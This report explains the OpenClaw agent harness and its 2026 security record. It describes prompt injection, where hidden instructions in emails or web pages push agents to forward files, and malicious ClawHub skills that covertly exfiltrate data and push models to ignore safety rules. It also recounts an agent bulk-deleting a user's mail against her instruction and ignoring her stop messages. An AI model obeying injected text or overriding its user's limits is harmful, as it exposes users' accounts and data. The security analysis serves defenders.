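# How AI model developers responded to OpenClaw in 2026

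## What OpenClaw is and how it depends on other companies' models

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets an AI model act as a personal assistant on its user's computer. The user writes to it in a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it carries out tasks such as sorting email, editing files, running commands and booking flights. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025, and it spread rapidly in early 2026.

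OpenClaw has no AI model of its own. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the software uses an existing model as its brain, and the user chooses which. Usually that model belongs to a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which trains it, runs it on its own servers and sells access to it. These developers had no part in designing OpenClaw, and they reacted to it differently. By mid-February 2026, Anthropic had asked Steinberger to change the project's name and OpenAI had hired him. Several developers also publish safety frameworks, policies that set out the severe risks they test their models for and what they do when a model reaches a set level of danger. Much of the later debate was about whether these policies apply to an agent that someone else built.

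### Origin and growth

OpenClaw began as Steinberger's weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, traced the project's front page back to 24 November 2025, when the program was called Warelay. That first entry is a commit (a saved change to the public code) with no accompanying packaged release. The front page first described the program as a "Personal AI Assistant" on 19 December. The name changed several times, including twice within four days in late January 2026 after Anthropic raised a trademark concern.

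Most accounts measure the project's growth in stars on GitHub, the site where Steinberger published the code. In *Introducing OpenClaw*, his renaming announcement, Steinberger counted over 100,000 stars and two million visitors in a single week. Scientific American reported about 116,000 stars around the time of that final renaming on 30 January. Willison counted 196,000 on 15 February, and the total stood at 247,000 on 2 March. The project gained roughly 4,000 stars a day between the final renaming and 2 March.

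A GitHub star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add without downloading the program, and few people remove it when they lose interest. OpenClaw's star count is therefore decent evidence of attention among GitHub users, most of whom write software. It doesn't measure installations, and it leaves out people who ran smaller imitations, such as NanoClaw, that had appeared by late February. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* cites the 247,000 stars in arguing that OpenClaw brought agents to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message. That seems too generous for early 2026, since somebody had to install OpenClaw first. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* requires basic comfort with the command line, a willingness to edit configuration files and a machine that stays on.

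Contributing code takes more effort than starring a project, and contributions were also high. Willison counted 10,000 commits from 600 people by mid-February. OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0, released at the end of August, credited 933 contributors, 569 of them new. Yet Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* treated the program as one readers might have half forgotten by then, because other products now offered the same functions, a decline that the star count could not have shown.

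### One request, step by step

OpenClaw is a harness, the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out the actions it selects. The model takes in text and produces text, and the model and harness working together are an agent. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka describes the agent layer as a control loop around the model and observes that people often treat the model and the product as one thing. OpenClaw becomes an agent when a deployer, the person or organisation that sets it up, connects it to a model and gives it access to accounts and machines. For most of OpenClaw's history, the deployer and the user have been the same person.

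In an everyday example from the version 2.0 announcement, a man's brother messages him to ask which iPad he bought for their father. Instead of searching old email for the receipt, he tells OpenClaw to find the answer and send it to his brother.

His message goes first to the gateway, the OpenClaw program on his machine that connects chat apps, tools and the model. The gateway checks who sent it. By default, a stranger gets a short pairing code, and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves the code. The gateway then matches the message to a session (a stored conversation) and queues it so that only one run at a time can add to that session.

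Next the harness assembles what the model will read. Each run begins with a fresh system prompt, the standing text that comes before the conversation. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, this contains guidance on using tools, a brief safety reminder, and files from the user's own folder. One of these files sets the assistant's personality, another describes the user, and a third holds a long-term memory that the agent maintains. By default, the files are limited to 12,000 characters each and 60,000 in total. More detailed daily notes normally stay on disk until the model runs a memory search. The prompt also lists the available skills, which are add-on instructions, sometimes with code, that teach OpenClaw a task. To save space, the list gives only each skill's name, description and file location, and the model opens the full instructions when it needs them. The harness also adds the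 earlier conversation and descriptions of the tools that the deployer permits.

All of this goes over the internet to the model developer's servers. The model returns either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives the details needed to run it, such as a mailbox search for "iPad receipt". The model has no direct access to the man's computer. OpenClaw checks that the details fit the tool's required format, runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model may then return a call to open one of the emails, and after that a call to message the brother. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the run ends once OpenClaw has confirmed delivery of a final reply to the chat where the request began. The record stays in a file on the user's disk.

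Firm limits have to be set in the harness, because it carries out the agent's actions. OpenClaw's maintainers call the safety wording in their own system prompt "advisory", meaning that it influences the model but doesn't enforce anything. The enforceable limits are tool restrictions, approval prompts before a command runs, a sandbox (an environment that isolates commands from the rest of the machine) and lists of who may write to the agent. The deployer can turn all of these off, and some are off by default. According to OpenClaw's security guidance from May 2026, the program by default runs commands on the user's machine without asking, and the sandbox is optional. The maintainers defend the missing approval prompt as a deliberate choice for a single user who trusts the setup.

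In February, Willison recorded a case in which OpenClaw deleted a user's email against her instructions. Summer Yue had told it to suggest what to delete from her inbox but to take no action until she agreed. The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses an old conversation to make room, and the condensed version left out her instruction. OpenClaw began deleting mail in bulk. Her messages telling it to stop had no effect, so she ran to the computer to halt it by hand. Her instruction was lost because it existed only as text in the conversation, whereas an approval requirement in the harness would have survived compaction.

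### What users hand over, and why

The agent generally becomes more useful as it gets access to more tools and accounts. A screenshot that Willison published on 1 February shows that one ordinary installation could read, write and edit files, run commands, search the web and control a browser. Users then connected their messaging accounts, email and calendars. If the browser is already logged in to a shop or a bank, the agent gets access to those accounts too. OpenClaw keeps the credentials for these services on the machine it runs on, many of them in files under a single folder in the user's home directory, alongside the keys through which the user pays for the model.

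The journalist at Scientific American gave the agent some voice memos to transcribe. It found transcription software online, installed it, and saved the transcripts to the desktop. Nobody had set it up to transcribe audio, and it could do so only because it was free to download and run programs. The other uses in the article, such as summarising an inbox or checking in for a flight, also depend on access, since each needs a live login. The magazine quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly on the trade-off between this usefulness and the barriers that normally separate programs: "The value proposition requires punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building."

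Model developers' own products were more restricted at the time. The Information noted in early 2026 that Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could reach only the folders its user chose, while OpenClaw had access to the whole computer. OpenClaw can also start work without a new message, because it can create scheduled jobs that keep running after the original chat ends. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also discusses its persistence. The agent carries stored information from one task into the next, which is useful for long jobs but also means that an error or hostile text can keep affecting what it does much later.

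Hostile text can cause harm through prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user. For example, a web page or an email might tell the assistant to forward private files to an outside address. A chatbot that followed this instruction could give a bad answer, but an agent with a mail account could send the files. The risk remains even when strangers can't message the agent, because it still reads whatever its owner asks it to. OpenClaw's security guidance describes prompt injection as unsolved. It also warns that resistance varies a lot between models and recommends the strongest recent one for any agent with tools. An OpenClaw agent's resistance to prompt injection therefore depends partly on how another company trained the model.

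### Subscription login and API key

Users can pay a developer such as Anthropic for the model in two ways. If they use an API key, a secret code tied to an account, the developer charges for each token, a chunk of text a few characters long. OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic*, from November 2026, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If they use a subscription login, they pay a flat monthly fee for a personal plan, and OpenClaw gets access through an OAuth token, a credential that proves the user has logged in without revealing the password.

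The flat fee appeals to people running agents because agents send so much text. The personal files in the system prompt alone can reach 60,000 characters, or about 15,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token. Sending that many tokens costs six cents per call at the Opus price, before any conversation is added, and one request can take dozens of calls. Anthropic charges a twentieth as much for text it can reuse from a stored copy, which reduces the cost considerably. Still, the bill for an API key grows with every task, while a subscriber pays nothing extra until reaching the plan's usage limit. OpenClaw's *Authentication* recommended an API key for Anthropic's models in February 2026 but also supported subscriptions. By August, setup began by looking for model access the user already had, including a ChatGPT or Claude subscription.

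The developer can see much the same information either way. It receives the full text of each call, including the user's memory file, the emails the agent has opened, and the output of commands. Passwords stay on the user's machine unless a tool reads one into the conversation. The developer cannot see the computer directly, so it learns what an action did only from the result OpenClaw sends back.

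The company serving the model can also get some indication of which harness is calling. When OpenClaw uses a long-lived Claude subscription token directly, its requests include a version number for Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Anthropic uses that number to decide which newer models to allow. If Anthropic rejects the number as too old, OpenClaw retries with the one named in the rejection. By November 2026, OpenClaw could also run the user's installed copy of Claude Code, which handles the login entirely.

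API keys and subscriptions differ more in what the developer can switch off. A customer with an API key pays for each unit of use, and the developer can cancel the key, close the account, or decline particular requests. Anthropic's newer models decline some requests, for example on cybersecurity grounds, and OpenClaw can then accept an answer from an older model. With a subscription, the developer also decides which programs the plan covers, so it can block OpenClaw for all subscribers at once while letting them keep their plans and use the company's own apps. OpenClaw's February documentation already warned that a Claude subscription login "can expire or be revoked". Someone who loses access this way can usually buy an API key and carry on with the same model, so the change is more like a price rise than a ban.

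### When the model runs on the user's own machine

People often describe OpenClaw as local software, which is accurate for the harness. MacStories reported that OpenClaw keeps its settings and memories on the user's machine as ordinary folders and text documents. But with a hosted model, the agent sends much of that text to the model developer every time it works.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. If the model runs on the user's own computer, the text can stay on that computer, and no company can revoke a key or change a price. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies, filter requests or notice misuse. OpenClaw's *Local models*, a guide from May 2026, recommends this setup as the strongest option for privacy and warns that local models "skip provider-side filters".

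The guide puts the hardware for comfortable use at around $30,000, for instance two Mac Studio computers at their highest specification. A single mid-range graphics card can handle only lighter prompts, and slowly. People with less to spend tend to use smaller or heavily compressed models, which are the most vulnerable to prompt injection. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* suggests the cheaper option of paying a hosting company to run the open-weight model. The original developer still sees none of the user's text, but the host receives it and can cut off the account.

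Deployers can combine hosted and local models, since OpenClaw lets them rank several and moves down the list when one fails. The guide advises people with a local model to keep hosted ones configured as a backup, in which case their text goes to a company whenever the machine at home is down. Deployers can also put Claude first and a local model behind it. If the developer cuts off such a user, the agent may carry on with a weaker model and the same access to files and accounts.

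## Security flaws, exposed machines and malicious add-ons

Anyone who takes control of an OpenClaw agent gets the access its deployer gave it, including the mail account, the files, the logged-in browser and the API keys billed for model use. In early 2026, an attacker could often take control without tricking the model. Some deployers had exposed their gateways to the open internet, the software had serious flaws, and ClawHub, the project's public market for skills, was carrying malware. Moltbook, a separate social network where agents post messages to each other, had also left its database open.

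Early reports often failed to distinguish exposed machines from compromised ones. An exposed machine is one that strangers can reach over the internet, though it may still require a password. A vulnerable machine runs a version with a known flaw. A compromised machine is one that an intruder has broken into. Nearly all the large numbers circulated about OpenClaw are counts of exposed machines.

### Gateways on the open internet

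The gateway serves a control page, which the owner opens in a web browser to chat with the agent and change its settings. Nobody else should be able to reach this page, but security companies disagree about whether OpenClaw's defaults kept it private. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a gateway that accepts connections only from its own machine unless someone changes the setting. According to SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, it accepted connections from every network by default. Both may be right about different installations, since the project's configuration file for Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, did open the gateway to the network by default.

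Many deployers opened the gateway on purpose. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, attributes this to convenience. People rented a cheap cloud server to keep the assistant always on, then wanted to reach it from anywhere. A private network would have made this safe, but it takes some effort to set up. Those who opened the gateway directly first got an error message, which included the name of the setting that turns off the failing check. Others placed a relay program in front of the gateway. OpenClaw then treated outside visitors as local and could let them in without a login. When it did require a password, it accepted a single letter as one.

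MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, recorded that a security researcher found hundreds of such pages on 25 January. The researcher could read the credentials for connected applications, and gained full administrative rights inside an agent's container by chatting with the agent. This was a demonstration and the researcher meant no harm, but it needed very little skill.

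Several companies then scanned the internet to see how common the problem was, and their totals range from about 21,000 to more than 220,000. The best-known figures are below, including a late one from CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

| Who counted | When (2026) | How | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Title of the control page | 21,639 |
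| Cruz, for Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Daily scans of OpenClaw's usual port, added together | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Icon on the control page | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard's live dashboard, as CyberDesserts cites it | Later in February | Continuous scanning | 135,000 |
| Censys data, as CyberDesserts cites them | 31 March | Several signs that identify the software | 63,070 |

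Differences in method explain much of the variation between these counts. SecurityScorecard first searched by page title, as Censys had, and found 24,034 instances. A search by icon raised the total to 40,214, of which only 23,505 showed an active control panel. Censys had searched for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it missed any gateway already running under the newest name. Bitsight counted every distinct instance seen over 13 days, including those that had since gone offline. The totals also depend on whether instances or internet addresses are counted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances were on 28,663 internet addresses.

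The highest totals for exposed OpenClaw deployments mostly reflect the date they were recorded. Penligent, a security vendor, traced the figures of 40,000, 135,000 and 220,000 to a single SecurityScorecard dashboard that journalists had consulted on different days. The dashboard refreshed every 15 minutes while OpenClaw was spreading fast. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's Jeremy Turner called the trend unusual, because exposure to a flaw normally peaks in the first scan and falls as people apply the patch. With OpenClaw, new users were arriving faster than existing ones secured their machines.

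It is unclear whether exposure had fallen by the end of March. CyberDesserts reports a 53 per cent drop, from 135,000 to 63,070, and credits patching and safer settings, but it is comparing one company's peak with another company's later count. Censys's own figures nearly tripled between 31 January and 31 March, though its search had changed in the meantime. CyberDesserts makes the sounder point that a fall would not show that agents had been restricted, because closing the port removes a deployment from the scans but leaves the agent with all its permissions.

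Censys found that most of the gateways it could reach still required a token, so a machine on one of these lists was not necessarily wide open. The share running vulnerable software is uncertain. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4 per cent as open to remote takeover, while Infosecurity Magazine, reporting on an earlier stage of the same research, put the vulnerable share at 63 per cent. SecurityScorecard also found that 78 per cent of active control panels still carried one of the older names, which suggests that they predated the January patches. That figure is based on the panels' titles and covers only those the scan could read.

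None of the scans measured how many machines intruders had taken over. SecurityScorecard published a "breach correlation" figure, which by its own explanation counts machines whose hosting organisation appears in records of past data breaches. A server that a hobbyist rents from a large cloud company could therefore be counted even if no one had touched its OpenClaw agent. Infosecurity Magazine took an early version of the figure, 549 instances, as a sign that attackers were already at work. SecurityScorecard also linked some addresses to state hacking groups, but it describes those links as a signal rather than proof.

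There is better evidence that people were looking for ways to break in. Cruz quotes a team that set up a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks, and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more capable ones ignored the model and targeted the gateway directly. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks across the internet, logged 52 requests between 10 March and 13 April from someone searching for files connected with OpenClaw and other AI tools. CyberDesserts reports that on 31 March the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs also use that port, so not all of the probes were aimed at OpenClaw.

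Almost all of the fixes are up to the deployer, who can restrict the gateway to the local machine, use a private network for remote access and replace any credentials that may have leaked. The maintainers removed the option to run without a password in the first version released under the OpenClaw name. But Bitsight's scans showed new installations of the older Moltbot versions, which allowed passwordless setup, even after the final renaming. Cruz couldn't identify why. Model developers can do little about exposed machines, because a request that an intruder types into the control page reaches the model through the same gateway and with the same key as a request from the owner.

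### Flaws in the software

The best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253, could be exploited even if the gateway was kept off the internet. (CVE numbers come from a public register of software vulnerabilities.) The victim only had to click a malicious link. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* that the link made the victim's browser connect to the attacker's gateway and send it the victim's login token. The attacker could then use the token to control the agent and run commands on the victim's machine. The flaw scores 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

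CVE-2026-25253 therefore put everyone running an unpatched version at risk, including those who had followed the documentation's advice to keep the gateway local. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), a report by the security company Hunt.io, describes a search for affected machines on 3 February that could find only those facing the internet, so it missed local gateways. The report also notes that the control interfaces store API credentials for several AI services. A thief could use these to run models at the victim's expense, which is one of the few ways a break-in at an OpenClaw user would show up on a model developer's own systems.

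The maintainers fixed CVE-2026-25253 and two other flaws on 29 January. One of the others let a malicious project path run commands through the Mac app, and the second let code escape from the Docker sandbox. Attack code for all three was public by early February. Techzine reported at the time that most exposed instances were still running older versions.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) collected 470 security advisories, each describing one flaw, that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit that ended in mid-February. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of that month, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch. The remaining 247 arrived over the next six and a half weeks, at less than half the daily rate of late February.

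The study sorts each advisory by the system layer where the unsafe operation takes place, and separately by the stage of an attack where the flaw would be useful. It distinguishes ten layers, from the chat apps to the user's operating system.

| Layer | What it does | February count | Count to 15 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 40 | 121 |
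| Chat channels | Receive messages and check the sender | 35 | 119 |
| Command rules | Decide which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's tool calls into actions | 40 | 69 |
| Sandbox | Isolates commands from the rest of the machine | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | Bring in add-ons from other people | 7 | 28 |
| Context window | Holds the text the model reads | 5 | 11 |
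| Three others | Operating system, model provider, links between agents | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 190 | 470 |

The gateway and the chat channels account for just over half of the advisories. The gateway also has the most severe ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Every other component relies on the gateway to determine whom to trust, so an attacker who controls it also controls the others.

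Many flaws in one layer of the software can come from a single mistake. OpenClaw supported 15 messaging platforms, with separate code to check senders on each. That code repeatedly relied on identity details that people on the platform could change, so a stranger could pass for someone on the approved list. The rules for commands had a similar weakness. OpenClaw compared the text of a command with a list of permitted ones, but the same command can be written in many ways, and researchers kept finding versions that the comparison missed. Fixing one of these gaps leaves the others open because the method itself is unsound.

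Suwansathit and colleagues argue that this pattern runs through the whole design. Each component applied its own trust rules, with no common policy. Three of the advisories, none rated above high, describe flaws that an attacker can combine to get from a tool call by the model to control of the user's machine, without logging in. A maintainer who looks at any one of these flaws alone sees a moderate or serious bug, and may reasonably treat it as less urgent than the combination deserves.

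Only 13 of the 470 advisories, less than 3 per cent, concern the text the model reads or the connection to the company that provides the model. People file advisories for faults that a programmer can fix in the code, and a model's tendency to obey a cleverly worded email is not that kind of fault. The low share therefore doesn't show that the danger lay in the harness and hardly at all in the model. The count does show that OpenClaw had hundreds of problems that a better model would not have removed.

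### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A malicious skill doesn't need a software flaw to work. OpenClaw loads a skill's instructions into the text the model reads and, as Suwansathit and colleagues note, treats them as coming from a trusted source. If the instructions tell the agent to download and run a program, the agent is able to do so and has an apparent reason to, because the user chose to install the skill and the agent is supposed to follow it. One skill in their study did this in two stages, entirely through text that the model read, and OpenClaw's rules for commands never applied.

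ClawHub made such skills easy to distribute. Ying and colleagues found that nobody rigorously audited a skill's code or verified its signature before it was listed. Fortune (2026) reported an early count by the group OpenSourceMalware of 14 fake skills uploaded within days. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. At the start of February, the security company Koi published a report, shared by the SANS Internet Storm Center, on all 2,857 skills then on the market. With the help of an OpenClaw bot, Koi found that 341 of them, about one in eight, were malicious.

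The two counts don't conflict, because OpenSourceMalware described one batch of uploads and Koi went through everything on offer. According to CyberDesserts, the security company Snyk found that 36 per cent of available skills carried a risk of prompt injection. A careless author can create that weakness without meaning any harm, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of ClawHub was malware. All three figures count the skills on offer. They don't measure how many people installed a malicious one or what those people lost.

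In late January, Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" with a scanner they had built for the purpose. The scanner reported nine security problems, two of them critical. The skill contained instructions for the agent to send data to a server under the skill author's control without telling the user, and wording meant to make the model ignore its safety rules. Cisco had picked a bad skill to make a point, so the test doesn't show how common such skills were. Someone reading the description on ClawHub would have had trouble spotting the problem, because the harmful part was a few lines of instruction in a file that most users never open.

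The project responded in February by running ClawHub skills through VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that Google owns. Skills flagged as malicious could not be downloaded, and suspicious ones carried a warning. This should work fairly well against known malware. It is weaker against skills whose harmful instructions are written in ordinary English, as the maintainers acknowledged, because a sentence asking an agent to forward some files has no virus signature and could be legitimate in a backup tool.

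### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook went online on 27 January, the same week as the name changes. It looks like Reddit, except that the accounts are supposed to belong to AI agents, many of them running on OpenClaw. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, did not help write OpenClaw, and the two projects had separate code and servers.

In early February the cloud-security company Wiz reported that outsiders could read and change Moltbook's main database without logging in. The site had not set access rules limiting each visitor to their own data. The database held private messages between agents, about 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in. Wiz told Moltbook, which closed the gap within hours. Wiz's findings did not show that criminals had already got in.

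The tokens gave access to Moltbook accounts, not to the computers on which the agents ran. But anyone who could alter the database might have reached those computers indirectly, by putting hostile instructions into posts that many agents would read. Whether an agent obeyed would have depended on its model and on what its deployer allowed it to do. The open database is also a reason for caution about the stranger stories from Moltbook, in which agents seemed to found religions or plan revolts. Censys had already said it was unclear how much of the content was genuine, and for a time any outsider who found the gap could have posted as any agent on the site.

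### What the maintainers changed, and version 2.0

OpenClaw's maintainers never presented early versions as safe for everyone. The installer displayed a long security warning, and Cruz reproduces a post in which Steinberger wrote, "Most non-techies should not install this." Cruz suspects most people clicked through the warning anyway. In mid-February the researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that the project was trying to keep its users alert, but that average users were unlikely to understand the problems fully. Shea-Blymyer also thought fixes could do little to ease the trade-off between an agent's usefulness and its safety.

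OpenClaw's sandbox makes the agent safer but limits what it can do. *Sandboxing*, a documentation page from May 2026, lists three settings. The first turns the sandbox off, the second isolates group chats and other secondary conversations but leaves the owner's main chat running directly on the machine, and the third isolates everything. A Docker sandbox has no internet access unless the deployer grants it, and by default it uses its own folder, separate from the agent's usual files. An agent confined like this is much harder to misuse, but it can't install software or work on the user's documents until the deployer makes exceptions, and each exception reduces the protection.

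The middle setting runs the main chat outside the sandbox, on the assumption that danger comes from other people in the conversation. But the agent also reads web pages and email in the main chat, and a prompt injection in either could lead to commands running on the machine itself. Even the strictest setting leaves the gateway outside the sandbox, along with any tool that the deployer has exempted. The 39 advisories about the sandbox are another reason for caution. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw didn't enforce isolation itself, so the strength of the barrier depended on how the deployer had configured Docker.

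TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* describes several new protections in version 2.0, which came out on 30 August 2026. When the agent needs a password, the user can now supply it through a masked request that keeps it out of the chat and the text the model reads, and therefore from the model's developer. OpenClaw shows where a plugin comes from before installing it, and can restrict the agent to files in its workspace. A user's approval for an automated task now lapses if the task starts behaving differently, which could catch an add-on that behaves well until it has permission.

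The sandbox, however, is still off by default. The new setup process also moves most configuration out of the first run, so new users are less likely to come across the sandbox setting. There is a case for leaving the sandbox off, because the people who still use OpenClaw tend to know it well and use it for a few narrow jobs, and they would soon switch off a sandbox that broke those jobs. But the same default also applies to the beginners for whom the project made installation easier.

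It is hard to say whether version 2.0 has fewer flaws than its predecessors, because the study of advisories stops in mid-April and about half of all the code changes the project has ever accepted went into this release. Many of the old flaws may be gone, but that much new code will contain new ones. The largest new feature, shared sessions, lets an administrator add other people to a live conversation with an agent, with rights that range from reading to full participation. Each of those people's accounts then becomes another way to reach the agent.

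Patches also protect only the users who install them. According to OpenClaw, the project put out 106 releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days, and then none for almost seven weeks before this update. TechSpot reports complaints through July that the gateway wouldn't start after an update, which gives cautious users a reason to wait. Version 2.0 also stores conversations in a new format that makes returning to an older version awkward, and the project recommends a verified backup before upgrading.

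## Anthropic's trademark request and the two changes of name

On 27 January 2026, Steinberger renamed Clawdbot to Moltbot because Anthropic had objected to the name. Three days later he changed it again, to OpenClaw, by his own choice. Anthropic's objection seems to have been the first reaction to the project from any model developer.

### The request

The program's name came from Steinberger's own agent. He built the first version on Claude Code, disliked how it talked, and told it to choose a personality and a name. It became Clawd, a lobster from space. The program became Clawdis in December, after the TARDIS, the time machine in *Doctor Who*, and then Clawdbot on 2 January, after he found the web address clawd.bot.

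Steinberger gives his fullest account of what followed in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for OpenClaw*. An Anthropic employee sent him a friendly email telling him to change the name quickly. He asked for two days to get matching web domains, social media handles and software packages. He learned from a second friendly email that the company's lawyers were getting uneasy. He settled on Moltbot because he had the domains for it.

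According to the project's documentation from the time, published under the name Moltbot, the email arrived at 5am and Steinberger had chosen the name by 6:14. Both versions could be true if the 5am message was the second email, though neither version identifies it as that. It is also somewhat unclear who at Anthropic wrote to him. Steinberger credited Anthropic's legal team in his renaming announcement. But according to Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email*, a summary of his Business Insider interview, he said Anthropic had sent someone internal instead of its lawyers.

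Neither side appears to have published the emails, so Steinberger's word is the only evidence of what they contained. He sounded angrier on X than in interviews. "I was forced to rename the account by Anthropic," he wrote in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Clawdbot Rebrands as Moltbot After Anthropic Trademark Dispute*. The post began "Crypto folks" and addressed people who traded tokens named after the project, partly to explain why the account had changed. He also wrote that he had asked to drop one letter and use "Clawbot", and was refused, but no other source supports this.

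There is no public sign that Anthropic sued Steinberger or sent him a formal demand letter. The email about uneasy lawyers carried an implied threat, but the press often used stronger words. The Information referred to legal threats, and IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network* reported that Steinberger changed the name to avoid a lawsuit. Steinberger gave way at the informal stage, but Anthropic's dispute with the security company Abnormal AI over its logo went much further. Anthropic first approached Abnormal informally, then sent a formal demand letter in November 2025 and eventually sued, as Axios' *Anthropic sues AI security firm Abnormal over logo* (2026) reported in July.

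### From Moltbot to OpenClaw

Steinberger said in his announcement that he made the second change because he had never liked the name Moltbot. TechCrunch reported on 30 January, in *OpenClaw’s AI assistants are now building their own social network*, that Anthropic had not prompted this change and had declined to comment. The Information attributed both changes to Anthropic, which seems to be a mistake.

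This time Steinberger got help with a trademark search and, as he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask whether the name was acceptable. Steinberger, who announced two weeks later that he was joining OpenAI, doubted that the company could claim "OpenClaw" but thought it right to ask. He had some reason for caution, because in 2025 OpenAI had won an infringement case against a company using the name "Open AI" (Bloomberg Law, *Owner of ‘open.ai’ Domain Appeals Trademark Suit Loss to OpenAI*, 2025).

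Someone also applied to register the new name before it was public. An application in the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/010* (2026) claims priority from an Austrian filing of 29 January, which means it counts from that date. Since the name was still secret then, the applicant was probably Steinberger or someone working with him.

### Likelihood of confusion

Under American trademark law, two names conflict if buyers are likely to think that the products come from the same source. *Likelihood of confusion*, a guide from the United States Patent and Trademark Office, explains that this depends on how similar the names are and how closely the goods are related. Dove soap and Dove ice cream can have different owners because few people would expect one company to make both. Courts and examiners also weigh other factors, including the new user's intent and any evidence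 that people have been confused. Nobody ruled on Clawdbot, but most of the relevant facts are public.

Names can be too similar in sound even when their spelling differs, as in the trademark office's example of "T. Markey" and "Tee Marquee". The lawyer Xavier Morales points out in Secure Your Trademark's *Anthropic Forces “Clawdbot” to Rebrand as “Moltbot”* that "Clawd" and "Claude" sound identical in American English. Morales, who sells trademark searches, cites a ruling that SEYCOS was too close to SEIKO for watches. Adding "bot" to the name of an AI product does little to set it apart. Three days before the change, Steinberger said on a podcast that he had checked and found no trademark. Morales thinks he searched for the exact word "Clawdbot", which would have missed a name that only sounds the same.

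Anthropic's position on "Clawbot" looks weaker. "Claw" is an ordinary word, it suits a lobster, and without the "d" it no longer sounds the same as "Claude". Another applicant, Di Wang, applied to register CLAWBOT as a name for AI services on 5 February, according to Gleanmark's *CLAWBOT Trademark*. An examiner may therefore have to decide how far Anthropic's rights extend.

The goods are closely related. TrademarkDir's *CLAUDE Trademark* shows that Anthropic applied to register the name for computer services in February 2023 and obtained the registration in January 2025. TrademarkDir also lists a second registration, for downloadable AI software, dated 23 December 2025, about a month before the request. The trademark office counts goods as related if people use them together or if the same people buy them, and many Clawdbot users ran the program on Claude. Patent Trademark Blog's *What are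 confusable trademarks and examples of non-confusable trademarks?* explains that the more alike two names are, the less alike the goods have to be for confusion to be likely.

Steinberger's announcement calls Clawd a "playful pun" on Claude, so he couldn't argue that the resemblance was a coincidence. But the pun doesn't show that he wanted anyone to think Anthropic had made his program, since a pun works only if people notice the difference. Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent*, another summary of Business Insider's reporting, traces the name to the little monster that Claude Code displays while it loads. If so, he had borrowed a character from Anthropic's product as well as a sound, which would have helped Anthropic's case. Briefly's summary of the later interview states that Anthropic owns a "Clawd" trademark, but it cites no registration.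 An American company can also gain rights in a name by using it, so a missing registration wouldn't settle the question.

Anthropic's case is weakest on evidence of actual confusion. No public account identifies a customer who took Clawdbot for an Anthropic product. The transcript of Steinberger's interview repeatedly has "Claude" where he evidently means "Clawd", which is good evidence that people can't hear the difference, but the transcriber knew whose program it was. Early users also had to download and build the code themselves, and people who can do that are likely to know who wrote it. Trama's *What the USPTO's Likelihood of Confusion Analysis Actually Compares* lists careful buyers and a lack of actual confusion among the factors that can outweigh similar names. That defence would have weakened as the project spread to people who had heard about it from a friend.

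Anthropic would probably have had the stronger argument over "Clawd" and "Clawdbot". The test for confusion between trademarks can be strict, and it has also been applied against Anthropic. American examiners initially refused to register "Claude Mythos", the name of one of its models, because they thought people would confuse it with an existing registration, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Get 'Claude Mythos' TMs Yet, USPTO Says*.

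### The case for objecting early, and the cost

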